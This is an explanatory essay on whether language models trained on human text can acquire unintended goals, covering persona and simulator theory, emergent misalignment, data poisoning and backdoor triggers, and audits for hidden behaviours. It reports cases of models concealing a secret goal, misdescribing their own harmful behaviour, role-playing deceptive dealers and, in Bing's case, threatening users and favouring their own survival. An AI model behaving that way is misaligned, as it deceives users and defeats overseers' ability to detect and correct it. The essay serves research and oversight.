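# Whether a language model that predicts human text could take on goals it was not trained on, and how poisoned data could supply them

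## Text prediction, goals and poisoned data: the basic ideas

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next word of a text, given the preceding words. ChatGPT and Claude are assistants that companies have built on such networks. The networks get most of their knowledge from an enormous body of text, most of which people wrote for their own purposes, such as selling something, consoling a friend, getting a program to run or, occasionally, deceiving someone. This raises the worry that a model might come to act on aims its developers never meant to give it, while its language still sounds ordinary. Much of the text also comes from the open web, where anyone can publish, so somebody might plant text there to supply such an aim.

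How serious either worry is depends on what the training rewards and on what "goal" means. People in this field use the word in at least three senses.

### Predicting the next word

Language models work in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe the training procedure in textbook form. The training program feeds the network a passage. At each position the network puts out a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program looks up the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next, takes the logarithm and changes the sign. The result is the loss at that position, and the loss for a passage of T predictions is the average:

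$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log p(w_{t+1}\mid w_1,\dots,w_t)$$

With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0 if the network gave the right token a probability of 1, 0.69 if it gave a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave a probability of 0.01. The program then slightly adjusts all the network's weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) to lower the average penalty, and moves on to more text.

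In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, a network reads "So long and thanks for" and gives "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next word. After "all", it gives "the" a probability of 0.77. If it then gave "fish" a probability of 0.90, the losses on these three words would be 0.82, 0.26 and 0.11, an average of 0.40. The illustration gives "your" a probability of 0.15 in the position of "all". If the passage had continued with "your" instead, the loss on that word would have been 1.90, and the adjustment would have made "your" more probable in such places.

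The loss formula has no term for truth, kindness or usefulness. Each token in a ransom note counts as much as each token in a thank-you letter, and the network can lower its loss on either only by predicting it better. The network's predictions do not change the passage during this training, because the program supplies the actual preceding words before each new prediction. To generate text, the software instead draws a token from the network's distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, so each new token depends on the ones already drawn.

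### From base model to assistant

A *base model* is a model that has had only this training. It continues whatever text it receives, and the continuation need not be an answer. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives an example in which a model still does this after later training. Claude Opus 4.6 received a polite request for a poem about cats, but without the formatting that marks a conversation. Instead of a poem, it produced a run of brackets and file settings, as if the request had been a line in a programmer's notebook file. That is a reasonable guess about where such a line might occur without the formatting.

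A developer can make a base model act as a rough assistant without changing its weights, by formatting the input as a dialogue between a user and a helpful assistant. The prompt may also begin with sample exchanges (Marks and colleagues mention an early prompt with fourteen of them). The most probable continuation of the assistant's part is then a helpful reply.

*Post-training* does change the model's weights. Jurafsky and Martin divide it into two stages. In instruction tuning, developers continue with the same prediction loss, now on instructions paired with correct responses. In preference alignment, they use pairs of responses to the same input, one labeled accepted and the other rejected, usually by a person. A reward-based algorithm then makes the accepted kind more probable. In the textbook's example, the user asks how to embezzle money. The accepted response is a refusal, and the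 rejected one begins by suggesting fake expense reports. The training signal in this second stage measures which outputs the developers prefer, rather than how well the model matches existing text, and that difference matters for where goals can come from.

The term *persona* links the two kinds of training. A persona is a character, real or invented, whose words the model predicts. To continue a speech by Barack Obama well, a model needs some representation of how Obama talks and what he tends to argue for. The same holds for invented characters. Marks and colleagues gave the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a story in which Linda wants a recommendation from her former colleague David, who has been quietly pursuing the same job. In the model's continuation, David writes her a lukewarm reference, which spoils her chances.

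The assistant that users talk to is also a persona. Marks and colleagues' paper is named after the view that post-training mostly selects and refines one character from the many the base model can already produce.

A persona takes shape during a conversation, rather than being fixed beforehand like a part an actor has learned. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) compares this to a game of twenty questions in which the dialogue system is supposed to have an object in mind. A human player picks the object at the start. The system, unless it has somewhere to write a choice down, just gives answers that fit its earlier ones, and it need not have chosen an object until the end. If the final reveal is regenerated, the system sometimes names a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well. Similarly, many characters fit the text early in a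 conversation, and each further line rules some out.

### Whose goal?

The *writer's goal* is what the person who produced a text was trying to achieve by it. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes a person as having beliefs about how the world is and desires about how it should be. From these, the person forms an intention to communicate something, which leads to an utterance. Only the utterance enters the training data. For example, someone who writes a one-star review may want to warn other buyers or to hurt a competitor, and the wording may be the same in both cases. Andreas acknowledges that this account is simplified, because people write some text with no particular intention to communicate and automated processes generate some of the rest.

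A *persona's goal* is the aim that best explains what a simulated character says and does. David, for example, wants the job. He does not exist, so no person has that desire, but attributing it to him lets a reader predict fairly well how he will answer Linda's next message. Shanahan and colleagues write only that a character can *appear* to have goals. They also concede that the distinction between playing an agent and being one begins to look moot once a system can send email or use other tools on the web. If a model playing a blackmailer sends someone a threatening letter, that person has received a real threat.

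The *model's own goal* would be an aim of the predicting machinery itself, separate from the aims of any character it simulates. Researchers disagree on whether such goals exist.

These three kinds of goal call for different evidence. A writer's goal is a fact about a person, and we can infer it from the text or sometimes ask. We can infer a persona's goal from behaviour alone, because it is defined as whatever goal explains well what the character does. Unexpected behaviour may show that the explanation was wrong, and further behaviour can then correct it. The claim that a model has a goal of its own is about its internal structure, so its outputs cannot establish it without a further argument about what produces them.

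*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) supplies the standard vocabulary for this last point. It deals with trained systems that are themselves optimisers, which roughly means that they search through possible outputs or plans for those that do best by some internal standard. The standard such a system actually uses is its "mesa-objective". Its "behavioural objective" is the objective an ideal observer would infer from its behaviour. The paper says that arguably everything has a behavioural objective, even bricks and bottle caps, though a brick's is trivial because it is just to do whatever the brick does.

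The common statement that a language model "has the goal of predicting the next token" is true in the behavioural sense that training has shaped the model to predict well. It is a separate question whether anything inside the model represents good prediction as an aim, compares possible outputs against that aim and chooses accordingly. A system can produce an efficient result without comparing options, as a river does when it takes an efficient route to the sea.

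Shanahan and colleagues argue that although characters may seem to want things, the simulator that produces them has no goals of its own, "not even simulated versions". They wrote this in May 2023 and were explicitly discussing the base model, before any reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues, writing almost three years later about systems with heavy post-training, leave open whether all of an assistant's goal-directed behaviour comes from its persona. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a model could have no goals of its own after pre-training and acquire one later.

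### What "a goal it was not trained on" can mean

The phrase is ambiguous in a second way. It could mean at least three different things, so two people could disagree about it at length and both be right.

An *inherited goal* is one that may appear in the training text although the developers never trained for it. In an example from Marks and colleagues, someone asked Claude Opus 4 what set it apart from other assistants, and the experimenters began the model's private reasoning with an unfinished sentence about not revealing a secret goal. The model completed the sentence with making paperclips, then reasoned about how to keep the paperclips out of the conversation. A machine that wants only paperclips is a stock figure in writing about the dangers of AI, and Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that any part of Claude's post-training encouraged that aim. The example is good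 evidence about where the goal came from, but much weaker evidence that the assistant has the goal in ordinary use, because the experimenters put the words "secret goal" into its reasoning. Marks and colleagues do add that assistants early in post-training sometimes express a desire to take over the world to make paperclips.

A model may also acquire a goal from examples that don't state it. This is a *generalised goal*. In the best-known case, Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained a model on insecure code written in response to simple programming requests. As Marks and colleagues summarise the experiments, the model then expressed desires to harm humans or take over the world, though none of the added examples expressed a wish to hurt anyone. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

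The line between inherited and generalised goals is not perfectly sharp. The base model's training text had certainly included people and machines that wish humans ill, so the model inherited the raw material for the insecure-code result. But nobody had written down a connection between that wish and an assistant that produces sloppy code. A sensible rule is to call a goal inherited if the training text that brought it out presents that goal, and generalised if the model reached it by extending a pattern in examples about something else.

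The last possibility is a *writerless goal*, one that belongs to no writer or character the model is predicting. Marks and colleagues describe how one might arise if developers post-train an assistant to keep users engaged. The network might develop a simple mechanism that switches between personas until it finds one that holds the user's attention. Each persona would have its own ordinary aims, and the system as a whole would push towards engagement even if none of the personas cared about it.

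Their other example is about concealment. In it, a model can produce two personas: Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to answer questions knowledgeably but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The training might produce an Alice who lies, or it might make the model switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, and Bob tells the truth when he says he doesn't know. The user doesn't get the answer either way, but in the second case neither character is lying. Both examples are thought experiments, not reports of something found inside a network.

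A language model can take on a goal it was not trained on, if that means an inherited or generalised goal. Inherited goals are to be expected, because the loss rewards accurate prediction of every sort of character. The evidence for generalised goals comes from experiments whose results surprised the field. The case for writerless goals still rests mainly on argument. These meanings also correspond to the senses of "goal" above. An inherited or generalised goal will usually be a persona's goal, which researchers can detect by watching what the assistant does. A writerless goal would be the model's own, so anyone who claims to have found one has to explain something about the model's internal workings.

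### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

*Data poisoning* means deliberately placing text in a training set to change how the trained model behaves, for instance by editing public web pages that developers will later collect. A *backdoor* is a planted behaviour that appears only when a certain cue, the *trigger*, is present. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a phrase that makes a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so the usual tests can miss the backdoor.

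## How predicting text leads a model to represent writers' goals

A reader who knows what the writer of a letter wants can often guess how the letter will continue. Andreas based his argument about language models on this fact. The training set contains only text, but writers' goals affect what they write, so a network that picks up signs of those goals in the first half of a document will predict the second half better than one that doesn't. Because training rewards better prediction, it should lead the network to form some internal representation of the writer's goals, even though nobody has labelled the documents with them.

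Andreas illustrates this with a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are". Grammar and general knowledge are enough to choose a next word. If that word is "sentient", the network then has to predict what else someone who believes this would say. Presumably very few people in the training text believe it, so memorised examples won't help much. The network needs some way to infer from one opinion the others that tend to go with it.

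He claims that the models of 2022, while predicting text, sometimes infer approximate and partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text, and of other people in it. He also claims that these representations help determine what the models predict. This second claim needs its own evidence, because a network may contain information that has no effect on its output.

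### The mixture formula

The argument also has a mathematical form. Let g stand for a goal that the writer might have:

$$p(\text{next}\mid\text{text})=\sum_g p(g\mid\text{text})\cdot p(\text{next}\mid\text{text},g)$$

The left side is the forecast that the loss scores. On the right, p(g | text) is the probability that the writer has goal g, given the text so far, and p(next | text, g) is the forecast for a writer who certainly has that goal. The sum covers all possible goals and weights each forecast by the probability of its goal. Bayes' rule gives these weights by multiplying how common each goal is among writers by how probable the text would be from a writer with that goal, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1.

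Suppose an office worker gets a message that appears to come from the IT desk. In 99% of cases the sender is an honest clerk, and in 1% a fraudster. A clerk's message asks for the worker's password with probability 0.001, a fraudster's with probability 0.2. This message does ask for it, so

$$p(\text{fraud}\mid\text{request})=\frac{0.01\times 0.2}{0.01\times 0.2+0.99\times 0.001}=\frac{0.002}{0.00299}\approx 0.67$$

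A fraudster is 200 times as likely as a clerk to make the request, which turns odds of 99 to 1 against fraud into odds of about 2 to 1 in favour.

The forecast of the next words changes too. Suppose the message may go on to threaten to close the worker's account, and that fraudsters add such a threat half the time and clerks 2% of the time, whatever came before. With the original weights, the formula gives the threat a probability of 0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 2.5%. With the new weights, it gives 0.33 × 0.02 + 0.67 × 0.5, or about 34%. If the threat comes, a network that kept the old forecast has a loss of 3.70, and one that updated has a loss of 1.08. Updating gives a slightly higher loss when no threat comes (0.42 against 0.03), but averaged over both outcomes it halves the loss, from 1.28 to 0.64. A threat would also raise the probability of fraud again, to 98%.

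The formula is an identity of probability theory that holds for any perfect forecaster, however it works inside, so it does not show that a network keeps anything like a running estimate of g. A network might learn only that threats tend to follow password requests. But a fraudster's aim also affects the greeting, the deadline, the link and the answer to a suspicious question, all in countless different wordings. A single internal quantity that tracks the aim can improve all of these predictions, so a network may learn it instead of many separate patterns.

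A version of this idea has formal support. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, Shai and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, on sequences from artificial processes with hidden states. The networks' activations, the numbers they compute as they process a sequence, contained the beliefs that an ideal observer would hold about the hidden state. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) shows more generally that a transformer minimising next-token loss must represent the probabilities of the whole future of the sequence, not just the next token. The artificial processes were much simpler than a person with a purpose, but a writer's goal is a hidden state in the same sense if it affects the text.

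Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, compared the behaviour of a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with Bayesian updating. They gave the model increasing numbers of question-and-answer exchanges in which the answers fitted a particular character, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist, and measured how probable another answer in character became. If each exchange adds to the logarithm of the odds, as in Bayesian updating, this probability should rise slowly, then sharply, then level off, and it did. Across five characters, the fitted formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with data left out of the fitting. However, the formula departed from standard Bayesian updating by giving additional exchanges less and less weight. The good fit also doesn't show that the model stores a probability for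 each character, because a system can behave as if it were weighing up characters without doing so.

### The simulator and its characters

The sum in the formula includes goals that conflict with one another, and a network can compute it well without favouring any of them. *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus published by the AI safety company Conjecture, gives the best-known version of this idea. It calls the trained network a *simulator* and the characters and other things that appear in its text *simulacra*. The essay compares the network to the laws of physics, which govern every movement of a student's pen during an exam. One student may fail and another may pass under the same laws, so a student's result is not a fact about the laws. Similarly, a fact about one character in a model's output, such as what it knows or wants, need not be a fact about the network.

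Janus derives the "prediction orthogonality thesis" from this. It states that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents that pursue any objective, with any degree of skill up to the limit of the model's own power. Bereska and Gavves (2023), in *Taming Simulators*, give the example of a story's hero. Stories usually give their heroes enemies, so a model that predicts stories well will produce enemies, even though they are bad for the hero. Janus adds that no single goal summarises the training text well. People pursue conflicting aims imperfectly, and many tokens, such as the year in a timestamp, do not serve anyone's goal.

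Bereska and Gavves go further. They hypothesise that a model optimised strongly enough to predict text will simulate the causal processes that produced it, which they call the simulator hypothesis. This claims more than the formula supports, because the formula only requires the right probabilities of words, and quite different internal processes could produce those. As janus concedes, a couple of pages of text severely underdetermine the real process behind them. A safer claim is that the network learns which goals go with which words, as far as the text reveals this.

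The *persona selection model* of Marks and colleagues applies the simulator view to today's assistants. It makes two claims:

1. During pre-training (the initial training on next-token prediction), a language model learns to simulate diverse personas, based on the real people, fictional characters and AI systems in its training text.
2. Post-training refines the model's representation of one persona, the Assistant, and users of an AI assistant are mainly interacting with that persona.

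Their case for the first claim includes the story of Linda, David and the lukewarm reference. They argue that to continue the story this way, the base model has to represent what Linda wants, what David wants and what David believes Linda doesn't know, as well as the story's implied author, who presumably wants some conflict. The example is suggestive here because a lukewarm reference is polite but serves a hidden aim. However, the prompt had already stated David's ambition, and the model described the reference but didn't write it. Whether anything besides the persona could have aims is a separate dispute.

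A persona is broader than a goal. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. Someone may write formally at work and casually to friends and still have one persona, because the persona and the situation together predict how the person will write. This consistency makes a persona worth inferring. The algebra of the mixture formula would be the same if g ranged over personas instead of goals.

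### What researchers have found inside models

Andreas tested his two claims on a simple, invented encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including propositions that contradict each other. He generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, every article by a single author, and trained a small network on them without identifying who wrote each one. A *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a network's activations, could identify the author's type from the network's state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average state for A-type articles, it produced A-type propositions 89% of the time. The network had learned which beliefs go together even though the encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself.

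The studies he surveys found related effects in language models that are long obsolete. Radford and colleagues (2017) trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found a single unit that separated favourable from unfavourable film reviews with 92% accuracy. They could make the network write praise or complaints by fixing that unit at its highest or lowest value. Li and colleagues (2021) read the states of objects in adventure games and laboratory protocols from a model's activations, with up to 97% accuracy. After they edited the activations to represent a beaker as empty, the model never generated an instruction to pour it out. Lin and colleagues (2022) asked models questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. About 38% of the answers were truthful with an ordinary prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and under 20% when it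 contained conspiracy theories.

Of these results, only the Professor Smith one is about a goal in the everyday sense, and its evidence comes only from the model's outputs. The beaker result concerns a belief. An intention to praise or complain is a communicative intention, but a very simple one.

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, looked more directly for the writer's goal. The opening of each test message shows whether the sender wants recognition or criticism. Both versions then end with the same words, in which the sender shares something they made, such as "here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." In the base versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, a probe distinguished the two goals with 99% accuracy on wordings it had not been trained on, where a word-counting classifier did no better than chance. When the messages only implied the wish, by mentioning a birthday present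 for the sender's mother or a portfolio entry, the probe was 87% to 95% accurate across six models, though word counting reached 65%.

A model could represent the goal without acting on it. The post-trained Qwen2.5-3B gave senders the recognition they wanted only 65% of the time, and otherwise offered unrequested feedback. Kwon then used *steering*, adding a fixed vector closely related to the one the probe had found to the model's activations while it wrote its reply. This raised the figure to 98%. Three of the six models showed a clear gap between representing the goal and acting on it. The work is a preprint by one independent researcher and tests a narrow contrast, but it is good evidence that pre-training alone can make a model represent what a message's sender wants.

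If text prediction leads to representations of characters, they should appear before anyone has trained the model to be an assistant. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) in 17 published versions of OLMo-3-7B, saved at different stages of its training. They had each version write about a character called Alex, who had either the trait or its opposite, and a second model picked out the coherent texts that fitted the description. They then averaged the network's activations for each set of texts and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction called a *persona vector*. To test the vector, they used it to steer the model on neutral prompts and checked how much of the trait appeared.

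Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training. The evil direction reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, but the humorous one hardly worked even at the end. Vectors from very early versions also steered the finished assistant, although they still pointed well away from their final directions (the cosine similarity was about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). The effects were moderate. In one comparison, steering the base model raised its average evil score from about 2 to about 14 out of 100. In a second model, Apertus-8B, the directions were present in the earliest available version, 1.4% of the way through pre-training, but evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the assistant.

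These vectors represent traits, which only loosely determine a character's goal. When the researchers sorted the "evil" texts by motive, they found that harm was sometimes a means to something else and sometimes done for its own sake. The share of texts with harm for its own sake grew early in training. Someone who reads the "evil" vector could therefore learn that a character is harmful without learning what the character wants.

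Evidence from finished assistants also supports this. Marks and colleagues cite work by Lu and colleagues, who found a direction that tracks how close a model is to its Assistant persona. The same direction exists in the corresponding base models, where it seems to correspond to helpful, professional human characters. Marks and colleagues caution that representations that survive from pre-training may be easier to interpret than those that post-training creates, in which case current methods would mostly find those from pre-training.

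Minder and colleagues inserted short first-person reflections into about 10% of the pre-training documents. In these reflections, a character judges the document according to a written set of values. The researchers trained models with up to 3 billion weights, then gave all of them the same post-training. On moral dilemmas that the training had never targeted, the larger model did 19 percentage points better when the reflections appeared throughout pre-training than when the same reflections appeared only near the end. The benefit shrank when the post-training examples did not match the character. So a character in the pre-training text can shape the later assistant, but post-training has to connect the assistant to that character.

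The most detailed study of goals in a stricter sense is *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026). It defines a goal as an internal state that is present before the action, can be realised by different means, and lasts while the action is under way. The researchers asked a coding assistant, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, to write programs that carried out two to four listed steps, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. They recorded the output of 122 attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in a text. In over 90% of cases, they could obtain a fitting description of the next step from this output three tokens before the code for that step began. When they inserted the output into the model as it processed an unfinished program in another programming language, the model usually wrote different code for the same step.

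The model's performance stayed largely intact when the researchers hid the task from the 122 heads, and fell sharply only when they hid it from a wider set of 250, so the model can also use other heads to follow the task. Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that the model repeatedly works out its goal from the instructions and the code so far, rather than carrying the goal forward as it writes. Because the prompt stated the steps, the experiment provides little evidence about whether a model can infer a hidden aim. But it does show that the model has an internal state that determines what it will do without fixing the exact wording.

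### Where the reward for representing goals runs out

The loss rewards a network for representing a goal only where the goal changes the words. Suppose the message from the IT desk opens with "Good morning", and clerks and fraudsters are equally likely to open that way. Bayes' rule then leaves the probability of fraud at 1%. If the two would also continue in exactly the same way, p(next | text, g) has the same value for every g, and it comes out of the sum:

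$$\sum_g p(g\mid\text{text})\cdot p(\text{next}\mid\text{text})=p(\text{next}\mid\text{text})$$

If a fraudster always writes like a clerk, a network's predictions don't depend on how likely it thinks each of them is to be the writer. It could be completely wrong about who is writing and still predict the text equally well, so training doesn't teach it to distinguish the two. The work on hidden states has the same limit. Shai and colleagues expect a transformer to represent the smallest set of hidden states that can generate the sequences, and that set would not include two states with identical futures.

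Representing a writer's goal may improve prediction very little, even when the goal changes the words. In the example, only about 0.3% of messages ask for a password. Updating after such a request reduces the loss on the next prediction by 0.64, an average of about 0.002 per message across all messages. A small network may well improve its predictions more by using that capacity for something else, such as spelling.

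Andreas names further obstacles. A network has to infer the hidden causes of text without labels, and networks trained this way often infer the wrong ones. In 2022, models could read only a few thousand tokens at once, too few to describe all of a person's beliefs and desires, though current models can read far more. Predicting what a person with a given goal would do may also require open-ended planning, but a transformer computes each token with a fixed number of layers. It can partly overcome this limit by writing out intermediate steps.

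## Why human-sounding words do not settle the goal behind them

A language model could write friendly, ordinary prose while pursuing a harmful aim. Readers may not be able to infer the aim from such prose, just as they can't tell an IT clerk from a fraudster posing as one by the greeting "Good morning", which both are equally likely to write. Training a model to predict human text makes its words resemble human words, but many different aims can produce the same words.

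### Two goals with the same loss

Suppose two networks can each write as an IT assistant. One writes whatever helps the worker. The other writes whatever keeps the worker's trust until it gets access to the company's bank account. Suppose also that nothing in the training text resembles such access, and that everywhere else the two aims call for the same words. Both networks might then give "Good morning" the same probability, and every other token too, so their losses would be equal. If D is the set of contexts in the training text, and q_A and q_B are the two networks' predictions, then

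$$q_A(\cdot\mid c)=q_B(\cdot\mid c)\ \text{for every } c\in D\quad\Rightarrow\quad L(A)=L(B)$$

The loss has no term for contexts outside D, so it is no lower for the helpful network than for the other. A network's behavior once it has access to the account depends instead on its *inductive biases*, the tendencies that lead a learning system to one solution rather than another when several fit its data. These come from the network's design, its random starting weights, the order of the examples and whatever it learned earlier. Training could plausibly arrive at the helpful aim because it is the simpler of these two, but that is a claim about the learner, and a low loss is no evidence for it.

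Exact agreement across a whole training set is hard to achieve, and more varied text rules out more pairs of goals. But small disagreements barely raise the average loss. If the second network differed from the first on only one token in a million, and its loss there were higher by 5, its average loss would be higher by 0.000005, so training would correct the difference only very weakly. Post-training has a similar limitation, because two assistants that give the same answer to every training prompt receive the same reward.

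### What behaviour alone leaves open

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that even complete knowledge of an agent's behaviour, such as we would get by watching a model in every possible situation, would not determine what the agent wants. The paper is about human preferences. It describes a person by a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) explains the person's behaviour π if p(R) = π.

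They prove that any reward function at all can explain any behaviour, given a suitable planner. A planner that ignores the reward function and always puts out π will do. Explanations also come in opposite pairs. Let −p be the planner that does with each reward function what p would do with its negative. Then

$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi$$

so someone who pursues money competently behaves exactly like someone who hates money and is reliably wrong about how to avoid it.

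Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the second one, absurd as it sounds. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Reversing two signs adds almost nothing to that length, so the absurd explanation is about as simple as the sensible one. Other absurd explanations are probably simpler still. One gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person actually does and 0 to everything else, which makes every human action perfectly rational. A sensible explanation has to include the details of human error, such as why an irrelevant number seems to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that sensible explanations are longer, but they do not prove it. Their results about simplicity also assume a reasonable programming language, in which operations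 like reversing a sign are short.

To infer people's goals from their behavior, an observer needs assumptions about what people tend to want and how rational they tend to be. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, and observation alone cannot supply them. People must share many of them, since they often agree about each other's motives. For a language model, the persona selection model could supply some. If the assistant is a human-like character, the assumptions people make about each other may roughly apply to it, but they might fail for a goal that belonged to the network itself.

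Developers see only a sample of a language model's outputs and infer a goal from it to predict the rest. Two goals that fit the sample equally well can lead to very different predictions. Even if an observer knew all of an agent's behaviour and had nothing left to predict, the choice between explanations would still matter to anyone who wanted to act on the agent's behalf, which was Armstrong and Mindermann's concern.

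### Pleasant words from unpleasant characters

Human writing is full of people who hide harmful aims behind friendly words, such as con artists, flatterers and charming villains. A model that predicts a romance fraudster's next message well will write affectionately. David's lukewarm reference for Linda is a milder case. These combinations of tone and purpose are well within the training distribution, so a model can produce them without having learned anything that people don't already do.

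Shanahan and colleagues describe a base model that a malicious user has prompted to sell cars for more than they are worth. One buyer knows a car's mileage but not its age, and another knows the reverse. To play a dishonest dealer well, the model should mislead the first buyer only about the age and the second only about the mileage. Each conversation might look honest to the buyer in it, but an investigator who played both buyers would catch the dealer because the answers would conflict.

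There is also some evidence that harmful behaviour can draw on characters from the training text. Wang and colleagues (2025), cited by Marks and colleagues, studied versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly harmful after narrow training. They found an internal feature that they could strengthen to increase the harmful behaviour or weaken to suppress it. The same feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training documents.

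### When a model's account of itself is wrong

In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested how well a model's description of itself matches its behaviour. They trained six versions of Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct, each on bad examples from one area: insecure code, or bad advice about finance, medicine, extreme sports, law or security. They then asked each version 350 questions on subjects such as stereotypes and dangerous advice, and used a second model to score the answers for harm from 1 to 5. In a separate task, they gave each version descriptions of a well-behaved and a harmful AI system and asked which it resembled more.

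The finance, medicine and sports versions chose the harmful description in 96% to 100% of runs. That description was accurate, since for 87% to 93% of the questions at least one of their ten answers scored above 3. Weckauff and colleagues call these *coherent-persona* models. The other three, the *inverted-persona* models, chose the well-behaved description every time, although by the same measure they gave harmful answers to 65% (insecure code), 97% (security) and 92% (law) of the questions.

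| Version trained on | Questions with a harmful answer in ten tries | Description it chose |
|---|---|---|
| Finance, medicine, sports | 87–93% | Harmful, in 96–100% of runs |
| Insecure code | 65% | Well-behaved, in every run |
| Security | 97% | Well-behaved, in every run |
| Law | 92% | Well-behaved, in every run |

The inverted versions also tended not to identify their harmful answers as their own. Weckauff and colleagues showed each version one of its real answers beside an invented one of the opposite kind, harmful or harmless, and asked which it would be more likely to give. The insecure-code version picked its own harmless answers 97% of the time, but its own harmful ones only 14% of the time. The finance version, by contrast, picked its own harmful answers 99% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same difference between the two groups, but it was smaller.

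These results are strong evidence against relying on a model's description of itself, but weaker evidence about hidden aims, because the harm was visible in the answers and the experiment did not test whether any aim lay behind it. Even the accurate self-reports may not come from self-knowledge, since a model playing a malicious assistant would call itself malicious. The inverted versions were not completely consistent either. On a scale where 1 means fully misaligned, they rated themselves between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original model.

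The paperclip example shows a related mismatch within a single reply. After Claude Opus 4 completed the prefilled sentence with paperclips and reasoned about hiding them, it said in its visible answer that it aimed to be genuinely helpful. A user who saw only that answer would have had no reason to suspect anything. In the mixture formula, though, the prefilled words had pushed the probability of a secretive character close to 1. The completion therefore shows that the model can produce such a character, but gives almost no information about how probable the character is without the prefill.

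### Searching for a hidden tendency

A determined investigator might do better than someone who asks one direct question. To measure this, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours for *AuditBench*. Each model has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to a country, and its answers rarely reveal it. An automated investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit succeeded if any guess was right.

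The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many varied openings, which the target model continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. A similar tool reached 53.2% by making the target write the user's next message instead of its own reply, a technique Marks and others introduced in their 2025 work on auditing. Both tools take the model out of the role in which it hides the behaviour.

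Success depended heavily on the tendency. Using conversation alone, the investigator identified a tendency about animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. Researchers planted all 14 tendencies, and some are habits rather than goals, such as making up citations, so the success rates don't show how common hidden goals are in ordinary models. They do show that a model can have a consistent tendency that an investigator usually fails to identify through conversation, even with ten guesses and the knowledge that there is something to find.

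### Harmful words without a harmful aim

Threatening words don't show that a model has a hostile goal either. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users with blackmail and said that it would probably choose its own survival over a user's. Shanahan and colleagues explain this as role-play. The training text contains many people who fear death and many fictional machines that turn on humans to protect themselves. If a conversation starts to resemble such a story, the likely continuation is what the character would say. They argue that a base model is "role-play all the way down", with no authentic voice to uncover, so users who provoke threats or abuse have not revealed its real nature.

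They apply the same idea to false statements. A model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup may say that France are the champions. It is then playing a knowledgeable person from 2018, and will give much the same answer each time someone regenerates it. If the model is making something up, the answers will vary widely. A model playing a deceiver may also answer consistently in any one conversation, so the dealer's investigator has to compare several conversations.

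In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested a version of this idea by examining a model's internal representations. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters from the past, including Darwin, and collected false statements that each character would have believed, such as that light travels through an aether. Using a probe trained on plainly true and false statements, they scored how true the model represented each of these beliefs to be, from 0 (typical of false statements) to 1 (typical of true ones). After training on 300 answers in character, the model spoke convincingly as the character, but the false beliefs' scores had risen by only 0.05. When challenged, the model defended those beliefs 14% of the time.

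In a model with emergent misalignment, by contrast, the probe's scores for falsehoods that denied or praised historical atrocities rose by 0.28, and the model defended false statements 56% of the time. The comparison is imperfect because the statements differ, and Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may measure plausibility rather than belief. Still, the results suggest that some harmful talk is a shallow performance and some accompanies a deeper change, though both can sound equally sincere.

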